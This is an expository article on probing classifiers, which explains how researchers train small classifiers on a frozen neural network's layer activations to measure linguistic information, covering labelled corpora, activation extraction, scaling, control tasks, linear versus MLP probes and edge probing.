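# Probing the layers of a neural network with auxiliary classifiers

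## What a probe of a layer is and what it is meant to show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network to find out what information they contain. The network has already been trained for another task, such as turning speech into text or English into French. Researchers record one layer's output for each word or slice of sound, and train the probe to predict a label from that output alone, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, or which speech sound a slice contains. If the probe predicts well on data it was not trained on, the layer's output probably contains information that correlates with the label. Doing this for every layer gives a layer profile, which plots the probe's score against layer depth.

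In older language software, engineers specified features such as "is a verb" by hand and could in principle look up how much importance the system gave to each. End-to-end training created a need for probes because a network that learns directly from input to output has no such list of features to check. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) describes probing as the most common way of linking parts of a network to properties of language. Other names for probing include "auxiliary prediction tasks" and "diagnostic classifiers".

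### Layers, activations and frozen networks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called nodes. Each node multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the final outputs are close to the right ones. Anyone with the trained network can read every weight, but as MIT News' *Reading a neural network's mind* points out, it is nearly impossible to work out what procedure the weights carry out.

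An activation, also called a representation, is the vector (list of numbers) that a layer outputs for one position in the input, such as a word or a short frame of sound. In the translation networks discussed below, each layer outputs 500 numbers per word, and none of them is labeled with what it represents. A network is frozen when its weights no longer change.

Three kinds of network come up repeatedly in this field. A speech recogniser takes a recording, cut into frames a fraction of a second long, and turns it into letters. In an encoder-decoder translator, the encoder turns the source sentence into vectors and the decoder turns those into words of the other language. Many translators of the 2010s used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) for both parts. An LSTM processes the sentence word by word and keeps a running memory, so its activation at one word also depends on the words before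 it. A transformer language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, learns to predict either the next word or a word that the trainers have blanked out. Each of its layers uses a step called attention to gather information from other positions, and adds the result to the vector already at each position. In all three kinds of network, the vector for a word or sound starts with little information about its surroundings and gains more as it passes through the layers.

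### The labels

A phone is a distinct speech sound. A phonetician might class the "t" sounds in "tea", "tree" and "but" as three different phones, although a speech recogniser has to write the same letter for all of them.

A part-of-speech (POS) tag gives a word's grammatical class in its sentence, such as noun or past-tense verb. A morphological tag describes the word's inflection in more detail. Belinkov (2018), in *On Internal Language Representations in Deep Learning*, gives the example of "wanted", a past-tense, indicative, finite verb. A language with rich inflection can have many morphological tags. The hand-annotated Arabic text in Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, has 1,969 of them, compared with 42 POS tags.

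Semantic tags label the kind of meaning a word has where it stands. Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, explain them with two sentences:

- Sarah bought herself a book.
- Sarah herself bought a book.

The POS tag of "herself" is PRP, for a personal pronoun, in both sentences, but its semantic tag is REF (reflexive) in the first, where Sarah is the one who gets the book, and EMP in the second, where the word only adds emphasis. A translator into Spanish has to tell them apart, because the first calls for *se* and the second for *misma*. The semantic tag set, which has 66 tags, also separates "this" from "that" and "every" from "no" and "some", all of which a POS tagger labels as determiners.

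The "herself" pair also shows why layers matter. If "herself" has the same vector in every sentence, that vector is enough to get the POS tag right both times, but no classifier can get both semantic tags right, because it would receive the same numbers twice. To tell the two uses apart, it needs a vector from a layer where information from the rest of the sentence has already been mixed in.

### The procedure

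*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure with separate notation for the probed network and the probe. The probed network is a function f that maps an input x to an output ŷ, for instance an English sentence to a French one. It learned this mapping from its own dataset, D_O (O for "original"). Given x, layer l of the network produces the activation f_l(x). The probe is a second function, g, that maps f_l(x) to a guess ẑ about some property z, such as the semantic tag. The probe needs its own dataset, D_P, in which each input has the correct label for z. This dataset does not have to involve translation.

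To probe for semantic tags, researchers roughly do the following. They run the frozen translator over tens of thousands of English sentences in which every word is already tagged. For each word, they store the 500 numbers from layer l with the tag. They train the probe g on these pairs, giving it no other access to the word or its neighbours, and then count how often g predicts the correct tag on sentences outside its training set. To test another layer, they repeat the process with a new probe.

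Probing produces a performance score, usually accuracy, which Belinkov writes as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P). The score depends on all four arguments, so a different probe or a different set of labelled sentences can change it even when the network stays the same. Whether Belinkov's example score of 87.8 is high or low depends on what a probe with poorer input would have scored.

The probe's training must leave f alone. Training works by passing the error backwards and nudging the weights that caused it, and if the probe's error travelled on into f, f's weights would shift so as to make the tags easier to guess. The score would then measure how well one can teach tagging to a translator, when the question was what the translator had picked up by learning to translate. The layers would stop being comparable too, since each probe would have altered the network it was reading. Alain and Bengio (2016),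 in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, liken probes to thermometers, and they block the backward signal at the point where the probe attaches. (They even suggest drawing the connection with the electrical engineer's symbol for a diode.)

Researchers sometimes deliberately let a probe's training signal change the network, which can improve the network but would spoil a measurement of it. According to MIT News, a group at MIT and the Qatar Computing Research Institute retrained an English–German translator to get the German morphology right as well as the translation, and its accuracy rose by 3 percent.

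### From word vectors to layers

Researchers were looking for grammar inside networks before probing existed. Belinkov and Glass trace this work back to Elman, who around 1990 trained small networks to predict words in artificial sentences and found that their activations grouped the words by lexical category. In 2015, researchers began training a classifier on the activation vectors and reporting its accuracy.

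Early probes were applied to word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector computed from the contexts it appears in. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers to predict part of speech, case, gender, number and tense from embeddings in seven languages (leaving out features that a language or its data lacked). A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. Köhn chose this kind of classifier because it can only divide the space into one unbroken region per label, with flat boundaries, so high accuracy means that words with the same label lie together. In one comparison, accuracy on part of speech was 94.4%, against 81.1% and 85.8% in earlier work that had first grouped the vectors into clusters.

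Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, applied the same method to facts about the world. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, to predict attributes of countries and cities from the vectors of their names. On places outside the training set, the classifier's error was about 30% lower than that of an informed guess. It predicted countries' international calling codes well, but did worse than the guess on their numeric ISO codes. Calling codes follow geography (those starting with 2 are African, those starting with 4 belong to western and northern Europe), and text contains many clues to where a country is. ISO codes, however, roughly follow the alphabet. A classifier can therefore predict a calling code from a vector that contains the country's rough location but not the code itself.

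Unlike an embedding, the network that Shi, Padhi and Knight probed in 2016 had more than one layer. According to Belinkov and Glass, the three researchers ran the encoders of an English–French and an English–German translator over annotated sentences and trained logistic regression on the activations. They found local features of the sentence in the lower layer and more global ones in the upper layer.

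### Probing for the network's own label

In the same year, Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to image classifiers. Unlike the probes described above, theirs had to predict the same label that the network had learned to output. For an activation h_k at layer k, the probe computes softmax(W h_k + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one.

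One of their networks was ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe on the raw picture was wrong 99% of the time. After the first of the network's 16 blocks of layers, the error was 94%, after the seventh 76%, after the thirteenth 51% and after the last 31%. The error rose only once from one block to the next, by one percentage point. Linear separability, the degree to which flat boundaries can separate the classes, therefore increased with depth almost without interruption.

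Some of that rise may come from the width of the layers. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio reduced each layer's output to one number per channel (a channel is one of the stacked grids of numbers that an image layer produces). This left 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last, and a linear probe can classify more accurately when it has more numbers to use. But width can't explain the whole rise, since blocks eight to thirteen all have 1,024 channels and the error still fell from 77% to 51% across them.

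A network's last step is itself a linear classifier with a softmax, just like the probe. Training penalises the network whenever that step gets the class wrong, which pushes the final activations into a shape that flat boundaries can separate. A probe near the top therefore tests for a property that training directly promotes. In the middle layers, separability is only a by-product of training, and Alain and Bengio were surprised at how regularly it grew with depth. They left the reason open.

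The result also bears on what a probe measures. By the data-processing inequality, if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Let X be the class of the picture, Y one layer and Z the next. Information about the class can then stay level or shrink from one layer to the next, but it can't grow. The probes still got better at later layers because the form of the information improved. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same picture as a dump of raw bytes. Both contain the same information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to react only if shown the photograph.

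This kind of improvement doesn't require training the network. In a small network for handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random.

Training puts no comparable pressure on a network to separate phones or semantic tags. A translation model isn't trained to output semantic tags, so its top layer has no need to separate them, and probe accuracy may rise with depth, peak halfway up or fall. The MIT and Qatar group studied such properties in 2017, in papers on word structure and semantic tags in translation models and on phones in speech recognisers. Broadly, phones and word classes were easier to predict from the lower layers and semantic tags from the higher ones.

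### What a good score might mean

People have drawn at least four conclusions from a good probing score, and these are easy to confuse. Belinkov notes that researchers in this area often use words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them.

The weakest conclusion to draw from a good score is that the property is present in the activation. Even this needs a baseline, because the probe may have memorised which words tend to be nouns. We also learn little about the layer from it, because the input sentence held at least as much information. As with the calling codes, the activation may contain a stand-in for the property rather than the property itself. A bad score is poor evidence that the property is absent, since another probe might have succeeded.

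A stronger claim is that the property is easy to extract, which the falling error in ResNet-50 measured. Ease of extraction depends on both the activation and the kind of probe, since a probe with a hidden layer may easily predict a label that a linear probe cannot. Of the four conclusions, probing supports this one most directly, at least as a comparison. Belinkov thinks absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to make, but accepts that better controls and measures now permit relative claims about extractability.

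Training optimised the whole translator for translation and gave no layer a target of its own, so the technique doesn't literally let researchers determine what task each layer is "optimized for", as MIT News wrote. Parts of speech may be easiest to read at layer 1 because they are a by-product of computing something else. The digit network also had useful layers before any optimisation. Belinkov and colleagues more cautiously call the classifier's score a "proxy" for the quality of the representations.

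People usually want to know whether the network uses the property that a probe reads. There was some hope that a linear probe would pick out only the features in use, but what a probe reads can differ from what the network uses. Belinkov and Glass cite a 2017 study by Vanmassenhove, Du and Way, who could read the tense from a translation network's sentence vectors about 90% of the time, while only 79% of the translations had the right tense. They took this to mean that some of the information is lost in decoding. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, so they can't prove that the decoder failed to use a tense it had available, but they do suggest that a readable property may not reach the output. The probe can't settle whether the network relies on tense, because its score doesn't depend on the translation. Finding out requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing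 the activation and checking whether the translation changes with it.

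## Preparing the labels and extracting the activations

Researchers usually take the labels for a probe from an existing corpus of annotated text or recordings, because annotating a new one is slow. The properties they probe for therefore depend heavily on which corpora exist.

### Choosing a labelled corpus

The 2017 studies of speech and translation networks used TIMIT, the Penn Treebank and a corpus of semantic tags. Researchers who compare languages often use Universal Dependencies, a collection of corpora in many languages, labeled with one shared set of tags.

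| Corpus | Label | Labels in the set | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | phone | 60 | 3,696 utterances |
| Penn Treebank | POS tag | 34 | 908,000 tokens |
| Semantic tagging corpus | semantic tag | 66, in 13 groups | 937,100 tokens |
| Universal Dependencies, English part | POS tag | 17 | 204,586 tokens |

(A token here is one occurrence of a word or punctuation mark.)

TIMIT gives the start and end time of every phone in its recordings. A speech recogniser produces activations at regular intervals, and Belinkov and Glass (2017), in *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, needed TIMIT's timings to identify the phone being spoken at each one. In their translation study, Belinkov and colleagues used the standard Penn Treebank split, with parts 2 to 21 for training, part 22 for development and part 23 for testing.

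The semantic tags are the work of Bjerva, Plank and Bos (2016), in *Semantic Tagging with Deep Residual Networks*. They drew up 75 tags from parallel texts in English, German, Dutch and Italian, and 66 of these occur in their data. (They count 930,201 training tokens, slightly fewer than the figure in the table, which is from Belinkov and colleagues.)

A program assigned most of these semantic tags by applying hand-written rules to each word's part of speech and named-entity type, and people then corrected some of the tags. Researchers call such labels "silver" and use "gold" for labels that a person has checked throughout. Bjerva and colleagues also made a gold set, in which one of them corrected the program's output, but it has only 1,718 tokens, which is enough to test a tagger but far too few to train a probe with 66 labels.

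Silver labels take little work to produce, but they contain the program's mistakes. Random mistakes limit the probe's accuracy, and systematic ones are worse because a probe can learn to reproduce them and score higher for it. Belinkov and colleagues trained and tested on the silver part, so strictly speaking their scores measure agreement with a rule-based tagger. This affects comparisons between layers less, since the labels contain the same mistakes for every layer, although rules based on part of speech may favour layers where part of speech is easy to read.

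A different drawback of Universal Dependencies is that its 17 POS tags are coarse, because they have to fit many languages. Separate features supply some of the missing detail. For example, VerbForm=Ger marks "asking" as a gerund. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, used Universal Dependencies for nine languages and trained a separate probe for each combination of language, feature and part of speech, such as case in Finnish nouns. They could probe for these features in only six of the nine languages, because the Chinese and Japanese corpora have no morphological tags and the Korean one uses a different scheme.

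A finer label set captures more distinctions but leaves fewer examples of each label. Ács and colleagues left out the rarest Finnish cases for this reason and kept 12. Repeating the experiment with a coarser set can show whether a result depends on the choice of labels. Belinkov and Glass did this with 48 phones instead of 60, and Belinkov and colleagues did it with the 13 groups of semantic tags. The layer profile kept much the same shape in both studies.

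Accuracy on two properties is harder to compare when one has many more possible labels than the other. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) predicted a word's inflection and its lexeme, the dictionary word it belongs to (*walk* for "walked"). They warn that having far more lexemes than inflections could explain part of the gap in accuracy between the two.

### Keeping the test set new to the probe

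Researchers divide the labelled examples into a training set, a development set for choosing the probe's settings, and a test set for the final score. Splitting by sentence, rather than randomly by word, keeps words that share most of their context in the same set. Otherwise, a probe trained on one word would already have received much of the information about another word in the test set.

Neighbouring frames of speech are nearly identical, so all the frames of an utterance have to go into the same set. Keeping all of a speaker's recordings together is better still, since the probe could otherwise rely on a familiar voice. Matched pairs of examples raise the same problem. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes probes that distinguish immediate from long-term choices, trained on pairs of texts that share a question. Both texts in a pair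 go into the same set, because the probe could otherwise rely on the wording of the question.

Splitting the data by sentence still leaves common words in both the training and test sets. If "walked" occurs in the training set, the probe can memorise that it is in the past tense, even if the activation contains no information about tense. The strictest remedy is to split by word type, so that no word in the test set occurs in the training set. This works for nouns and verbs, but not for tags that belong to only a handful of words, like the semantic tag for "every". It is also impossible when the label is the lexeme, since the probe can't predict a lexeme that is absent from its training set. Li and Subramani instead stratified their data, keeping the proportions of the labels equal across the three sets, and used a control task to estimate how much their probes memorised.

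It is unclear how much these decisions matter in general. Belinkov noted in 2021 that hardly anyone had studied how the size and composition of the probing dataset affect results.

### Running the network and recording every layer

Li and Subramani probed 25 language models, from BERT Base, which has 110 million weights, to Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion. They took their words from Universal Dependencies corpora in six languages and tested each model only on languages it had been trained on. For every model, they did the following:

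1. Feed in a complete sentence, so that each word has its normal context.
2. Let the model's own tokeniser cut the sentence into the pieces the model works with.
3. Run the frozen model once and record the activation at the target word's position in every layer.
4. If the tokeniser has split the word, keep the activation of its last piece.
5. Store the activation with the word's lexeme and inflection.

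Researchers also record the input embeddings, which they count as layer 0. *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi, 2021) therefore gives 13 layers for networks usually said to have 12. In these networks, the vector at layer 0 depends only on the word piece and its position in the sentence, so any improvement over layer 0 comes from the network's own processing, including what it gathers from other words. In a speech recogniser, the equivalent of layer 0 is the spectrogram, a record of how strong each frequency is at each moment.

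Storing the activations means the network has to run only once, however many probes are trained, but the files can become a problem because of their size. A 12-layer network with 768 numbers per layer produces about 10,000 numbers per token, or roughly 36 gigabytes for the training part of the Penn Treebank at four bytes per number. For the network in *Temporal Preference Concepts*, which has 36 layers of 2,560 numbers, the activations for the same text would take about 335 gigabytes.

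### Matching activations to labels

DeepSpeech2, the recogniser that Belinkov and Glass studied, takes in a 20-millisecond frame of sound every 10 milliseconds. Each frame's label is the phone the speaker is uttering at that time, though a frame at the boundary between two phones contains some of both. The 3,696 training utterances yield 988,012 frames. A long vowel may fill a dozen frames in a row, so there are fewer independent examples than frames.

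Labels have to be matched to activations differently in the higher layers. DeepSpeech2's first two layers are convolutions that slide a window along the recording two steps at a time. Each layer roughly halves the number of activations, leaving 493,983 after the first and 233,916 after the second. Each activation then represents a longer stretch of sound, which may include more than one phone. Belinkov and Glass therefore also ran the trained convolutions one step at a time, which kept the time resolution and made the drop in accuracy at the top layers smaller.

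In text models, tokenisers split many words into pieces. In data from Ács and colleagues, the tokeniser of mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, splits 14% of English words, 67% of Finnish words and 76% of Korean words. A label such as "inessive case" belongs to the whole word, so researchers have to use the activation of one piece or combine the activations of several.

The choice of word piece can matter more than the choice of layer. Finnish, for example, marks case with an ending, so *talossa* ("in the house") is *talo* plus *-ssa*. When Ács and colleagues probed mBERT's sixth layer for the case of Finnish nouns, accuracy was 33.0% with the first piece of each word and 90.7% with the last. Arabic case was the only one of their 14 tasks where the first piece did better, with 76.5% against 73.3% for the last. They suggest that modern Arabic often drops its case endings. If so, the best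 clue may be a preposition just before the word.

The gap between the first and last piece was widest in the lower layers. For Finnish case, probes on the last piece were up to eight times as accurate as probes on the first. In higher layers, attention has had more chances to carry information from the ending to the first piece. A researcher who probed only first pieces could therefore conclude that the network computes case in its upper layers, when the last piece already contained the information in the lower ones.

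In XLM-RoBERTa, another multilingual network, the first piece is an especially poor choice for representing a Chinese or Japanese word. The tokeniser puts a start marker before each word, and in around nine out of ten words in these languages the marker becomes a separate piece, so the first piece contains none of the word's characters.

Researchers can also average the pieces, or train a small network to weight them. In the study by Ács and colleagues, learned weights gave the best results on morphology, and the last piece got the largest weight more than 80% of the time. But learning the weights nearly doubled the number of parameters to train, from about 40,000 to 77,000, which makes it harder to tell whether the information came from the layer or from the probe. Taking the last piece adds no parameters. Durrani and colleagues did this, as did Li and Subramani, who caution that it may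 not be the best choice for every model.

Some labels belong to a whole sentence or answer, so researchers need to reduce many vectors to one. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which is about detecting made-up claims in a model's answers, averages only the vectors at the answer's positions. Averaging gives every position equal weight, so a property that shows up at only one word gets diluted. In a model that processes text from left to right, researchers can instead use the vector at the last position, the only one with access to the whole text.

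### Reading a current transformer

Each layer of a current transformer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the effect of block i as

H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(RMSNorm(H_i)).

H_i contains the vectors at all positions before the block, and F_i is what the block computes. RMSNorm(h) = √d · h/‖h‖ rescales a vector h with d entries to a fixed length, so the block receives the vector's direction but not its original length. Researchers call the running total H the residual stream.

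A probe can read the residual stream after a whole layer, the stream between the two blocks, or F_i's output before the network adds it to the stream. These are different vectors, so researchers have to report which one they used. Li and Subramani read the residual stream and also tried the attention block's output, which gave lower accuracy. This is unsurprising, since a block's output contains only what that block adds, while the stream also carries what earlier blocks added. The network normalises the stream once more before producing its output, so it also matters whether researchers recorded the last layer before or after this step.

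Most of today's language models work from left to right, with a mask that stops each position from drawing on later ones. In such a model, "Book" has the same activation at every layer in "Book a table" and "Book prices rose", because the words that show it is a verb in the first and a noun in the second come later. No probe can label both correctly from that activation. A translation model whose LSTM encoder runs in one direction has the same limitation. BERT has no such mask, so its activations can reflect the words on both sides, and it may score better than a left-to-right model for that reason alone. With a left-to-right model, researchers can read the activation at a later position instead, but then the probe has to find information about one word in another word's vector.

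The mask also makes the first piece of a split word a bad choice in these models, because its activation can't contain any information about the word's ending except what can be predicted from the earlier text.

#### Extreme values

In many transformers, a few entries of the residual stream are enormous at a few positions. Sun and colleagues found that one or two early blocks add these values. Each later block only adds to the stream, so the values persist until blocks near the end add equally large values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, they appear at block 4 and disappear at block 62. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), they occur most often at the first token, followed by punctuation and words with little meaning of their own, such as "the" and "of".

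Li and Subramani found values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, even though Sun and colleagues include Llama 3 8B among the models with extreme values. The tokenisers may explain the difference. Llama's tokeniser puts a start marker before the text, and the extreme values probably fall on that marker, which a word probe never reads. Qwen's tokeniser adds no start marker, so the extreme values would fall on the first word of the sentence.

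These early positions give a probe very little information, because their vectors are nearly the same for every input. They can also skew an average. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that pooling early positions with later ones badly distorts statistics about the size of activations. It is therefore sensible to leave out the first token or put a marker before the text.

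#### Scaling

Even without extreme values, some entries of an activation vary much more than others. Most linear probes are trained with a penalty on the square of each weight, to keep them from fitting noise. Suppose one entry typically varies by 100 and another by 0.1. To change the probe's score by one point, the first needs a weight of 0.01 and the second a weight of 10, so the penalty on the second is a million times larger. The probe will rely more on the first entry even if the second is more informative.

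The usual remedy is to standardise each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that most earlier studies used raw activations, and that standardising doesn't affect whether flat boundaries can separate the labels. It does change which boundary a penalised probe finds. Researchers should calculate the means and standard deviations from the training set alone, so that no information about the test set reaches the probe, and use the same values on new data.

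Standardising doesn't solve the problem of extreme values. If one word in twenty has a value of 8,000 in some entry and the rest differ by about 1, the standard deviation is about 1,700, and dividing by it nearly erases the differences among ordinary words. Rescaling each activation to the same length avoids this because it treats every position separately. For the concepts it tested, *A Geometric Account* found that probes trained on these unit-length activations were almost as accurate as probes trained on raw ones, while probes given only the length did little better than chance.

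### Properties that no one has named

An ordinary probe can find only properties that someone has thought of and annotated, so it won't reveal that a network groups words in a way no linguist has labelled. Belinkov points out that this reliance on labels restricts the work to existing datasets, often in English, and to properties that researchers already expect to matter for the network's task.

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, tried to let the categories emerge from the activations. They gave their probe only yes-or-no labels, such as whether a phrase is a named entity (a person, place, date, quantity and so on), without saying which type. Inside the probe were 32 unnamed classes. For an input x, class i gets the score W_i x, where W_i is a row of learned weights, and the probe computes

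P(yes | x) = S / (1 + S), where S = Σ e^{W_i x}.

A high score for any one class is enough for a "yes", so different classes can specialise in different kinds of entity. After training, Michael and colleagues assigned each phrase to its highest-scoring class and compared the resulting groups with the types that human annotators used.

The formula doesn't require the probe to use more than one class, and at first it used few. On activations from BERT-large, the named entities fell into the equivalent of 2.85 equally sized groups, compared with 9.71 for the types assigned by humans. Michael and colleagues then added two terms to the training objective, one rewarding the use of many classes overall and the other rewarding a confident choice for each phrase. This raised the number to 7.00, but accuracy on the yes-or-no question fell from 96% to 88%.

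Some of the groups resembled familiar types. One group from ELMo, an older network built from LSTMs, closely matched the human category of persons, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines how pure a group is with how complete it is, and 1 is a perfect match). BERT scored only 0.48 on persons because it grouped people with countries and nationalities, but it scored 0.70 on dates, compared with ELMo's 0.38. Neither network had a group for laws, languages or events.

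Other groups combined parts of different human types. Annotators separate cardinal numbers ("three") from ordinal ones ("third"), but both networks grouped cardinals up to about seven with the ordinals and kept larger numbers separate. A standard probe trained on the annotators' types would not have shown this. Trained on the human labels, a standard probe on BERT reached an F1 of 0.87 on named entities, compared with 0.48 for the unnamed classes, so it can recover distinctions that are far from the most prominent ones in the activations.

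Michael and colleagues describe their test as having high specificity but low power. A match between a group and a known category is strong evidence that the category is prominent in the activations, because the probe was trained without that category's label. The lack of a match does not rule out the category's presence. The experiment also doesn't show how the results vary by layer, because the probe read a learned mixture of all the layers.

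The method also reduces the need for annotation but does not eliminate it. The split between small and large numbers emerged only because people had already marked which phrases were named entities, and a different yes-or-no question would have produced different groups.

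## Choosing and training the classifier

Once the activations and labels are ready, researchers choose a type of classifier to train on them. Most use either a linear probe or a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has at least one hidden layer of its own. To predict relations between words, such as which noun is the subject of a verb, a probe must take more than one activation as input.

### Linear and MLP probes

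A linear probe applies Alain and Bengio's formula to an activation h:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

W has one row of weights per label, and b has one offset per label. An MLP probe with one hidden layer computes a new vector from h and classifies that instead:

p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

Here g is usually ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It allows the boundaries between labels to bend. Without it, the two tables of weights would multiply out into a single table, and the probe would be linear.

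Both kinds of probe usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss over N training examples:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(zᵢ | hᵢ)

The term p(zᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label of example i. A correct label with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the sum the most.

An MLP probe has many more parameters than a linear probe. For a translation network with 500 numbers per activation and 34 POS tags, a linear probe has 34 × 500 weights and 34 offsets, or 17,034 parameters. An MLP probe with 500 hidden units has 500 × 500 weights and 500 offsets in its hidden layer, plus another 17,034 parameters in its output layer, for a total of 267,534.

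Li and Subramani fitted their linear probes by ridge regression, which doesn't adjust the weights step by step. They put the activations into a table X with one row per word, and the labels into a table Y, where each row has a 1 for the correct label and a 0 for every other label. Ridge regression minimises ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖², the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, and the best weights have an exact formula:

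W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Li and Subramani used λ = 0.01. W has one column per label here because the activations are rows. The probe predicts the label with the highest score.

This formula requires no learning rate, random starting point or decision about when to stop. Most of the computation goes into inverting XᵀX + λI, which doesn't involve the labels, so researchers can reuse one inversion for every property they want to predict from the same words. However, squared error suits classification less well. If the correct label should score 1, squared error penalizes scores of 3 and −1 equally, although only −1 is likely to produce a wrong guess.

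### What a larger probe can learn by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained probes to predict it from the first LSTM layer of ELMo. The network can't have learned anything about these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, and an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units got 92.8%. On real part-of-speech tags, the two probes scored almost the same, 97.2% and 97.3%, but the MLP probe could have tagged most of the words from memory.

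The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang also trained an MLP probe with 10 hidden units, and a linear probe that reduced the activation to 10 numbers before scoring the tags. Each has about 10,700 parameters with ELMo's 1,024 numbers per word and 45 tags, and the main difference is that only the MLP probe has a ReLU. The MLP probe memorised 80.6% of the random tags and the linear one 64.0%, while their accuracy on real tags was nearly the same (97.2% and 97.0%). An ordinary linear probe has over four times as many parameters as the small MLP probe but memorised fewer of the random tags.

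An MLP probe can also work out a property that the network never computed. Suppose that one entry of an activation, s, is +1 if the subject of the sentence is plural and −1 if it is singular, and that another entry, v, does the same for the verb. Subject and verb agree if s = v. No linear probe can get all four combinations of s and v right, because no straight line separates the two that agree from the two that don't. An MLP probe needs only two hidden units, since

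ReLU(s + v) + ReLU(−s − v)

equals 2 when they agree and 0 when they don't. A perfect score from this probe has two possible explanations. The network may represent agreement in a non-linear form, or it may represent only the two numbers and leave the comparison to the probe.

### Linear or non-linear

The usual argument for linear probes is that they read information in a form that the next layer could also use. For each label, a linear probe computes a weighted sum, just as a node does. If the probe can separate nouns from verbs, a node in the next layer could do so too, given the right weights. Information in this form is easy for the network to use, but it could also use other forms. In a transformer, for example, the feed-forward block has its own hidden layer, so a single block could compute whether s and v agree.

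The argument for MLP probes is that training does not force a network to store a property linearly, and a linear probe will miss a property stored in another form. Hewitt and Liang attribute this argument to a 2018 study by Conneau and colleagues. Some researchers go further and recommend the most powerful probe available, because they want to estimate all the information in a layer, however hard it is to extract.

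In early studies, MLP probes scored higher than linear ones, but the ranking of the layers or networks stayed much the same. Belinkov, whose own work is among these studies, describes this evidence as somewhat anecdotal. Li and Subramani's results largely agree with it. Their MLP probes were slightly more accurate than the linear ones at most depths, and with both kinds of probe, inflection remained predictable throughout the network while the lexeme became harder to predict in later layers.

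The results change when probes are compared by selectivity, which is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang's linear and MLP probes were both slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, so the ranking of the layers depended more on the measure than on the kind of probe. In Li and Subramani's study, linear probes were usually more selective than MLP probes, which suggests that part of the MLP's extra accuracy came from memorising. The exception was Turkish, where the MLP probe was more selective in several families of models, especially for lexemes, so a linear probe alone would have missed some information.

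A linear probe is thus a sensible default for comparing layers, and an MLP probe is useful as a check when the linear one finds little. The MLP can often have far fewer than the usual hundreds of hidden units. For part-of-speech tags, Hewitt and Liang lost only 0.1 points of accuracy when they went from 1,000 units to 10.

### Edge probing

A POS probe can label each word separately, but some facts involve two words, such as the fact that Mary is the one who pushes in "Mary pushed John". *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) developed edge probing for such cases. The probe receives one or two spans, each a word or a run of neighbouring words, and predicts a label for the span or for the relation between the two.

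This format fits many kinds of annotation. With a single span, the label can be a part of speech, a type of phrase or a type of named entity. With two spans, it can be a grammatical relation such as subject, a semantic role such as agent, or whether "Obama" and "the former president" refer to the same person. The probe works as follows:

1. A learned linear map reduces every activation in a span to 256 numbers. Each of the two spans has its own map, so the probe can extract different information from a verb and from its subject.
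2. The probe combines the vectors within each span into one, using learned weights.
3. It joins the two resulting vectors and passes them through a two-layer MLP.
4. It computes a separate probability for each label with the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Softmax probabilities have to add up to one, so a higher probability for one label leaves less for the others. The sigmoid allows several labels to be true at once, which some of the tasks require. One task is to identify which properties hold of a participant in an event. In a pushing event, for example, Mary may both be aware of the pushing and still exist afterwards. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which treats each label as a yes-or-no question.

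The probe receives only the activations inside the spans. If it correctly labels "Mary" as the agent, any information it used from the rest of the sentence must have reached the activations of "Mary" through the network itself. However, human annotators supply the spans, so a high score doesn't mean that the probe could have found the phrases on its own.

Tenney and colleagues designed the probe to have limited power, but for BERT-base, with 768 numbers per activation, the two linear maps alone have 393,728 parameters. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) describes a simpler version that replaces the MLP with a direct linear step from the activations to the labels, to make the probe more selective. For most networks, the original study fed the probe a learned mixture of layers, producing one score per network and task. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) later applied edge probing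 to BERT's individual layers.

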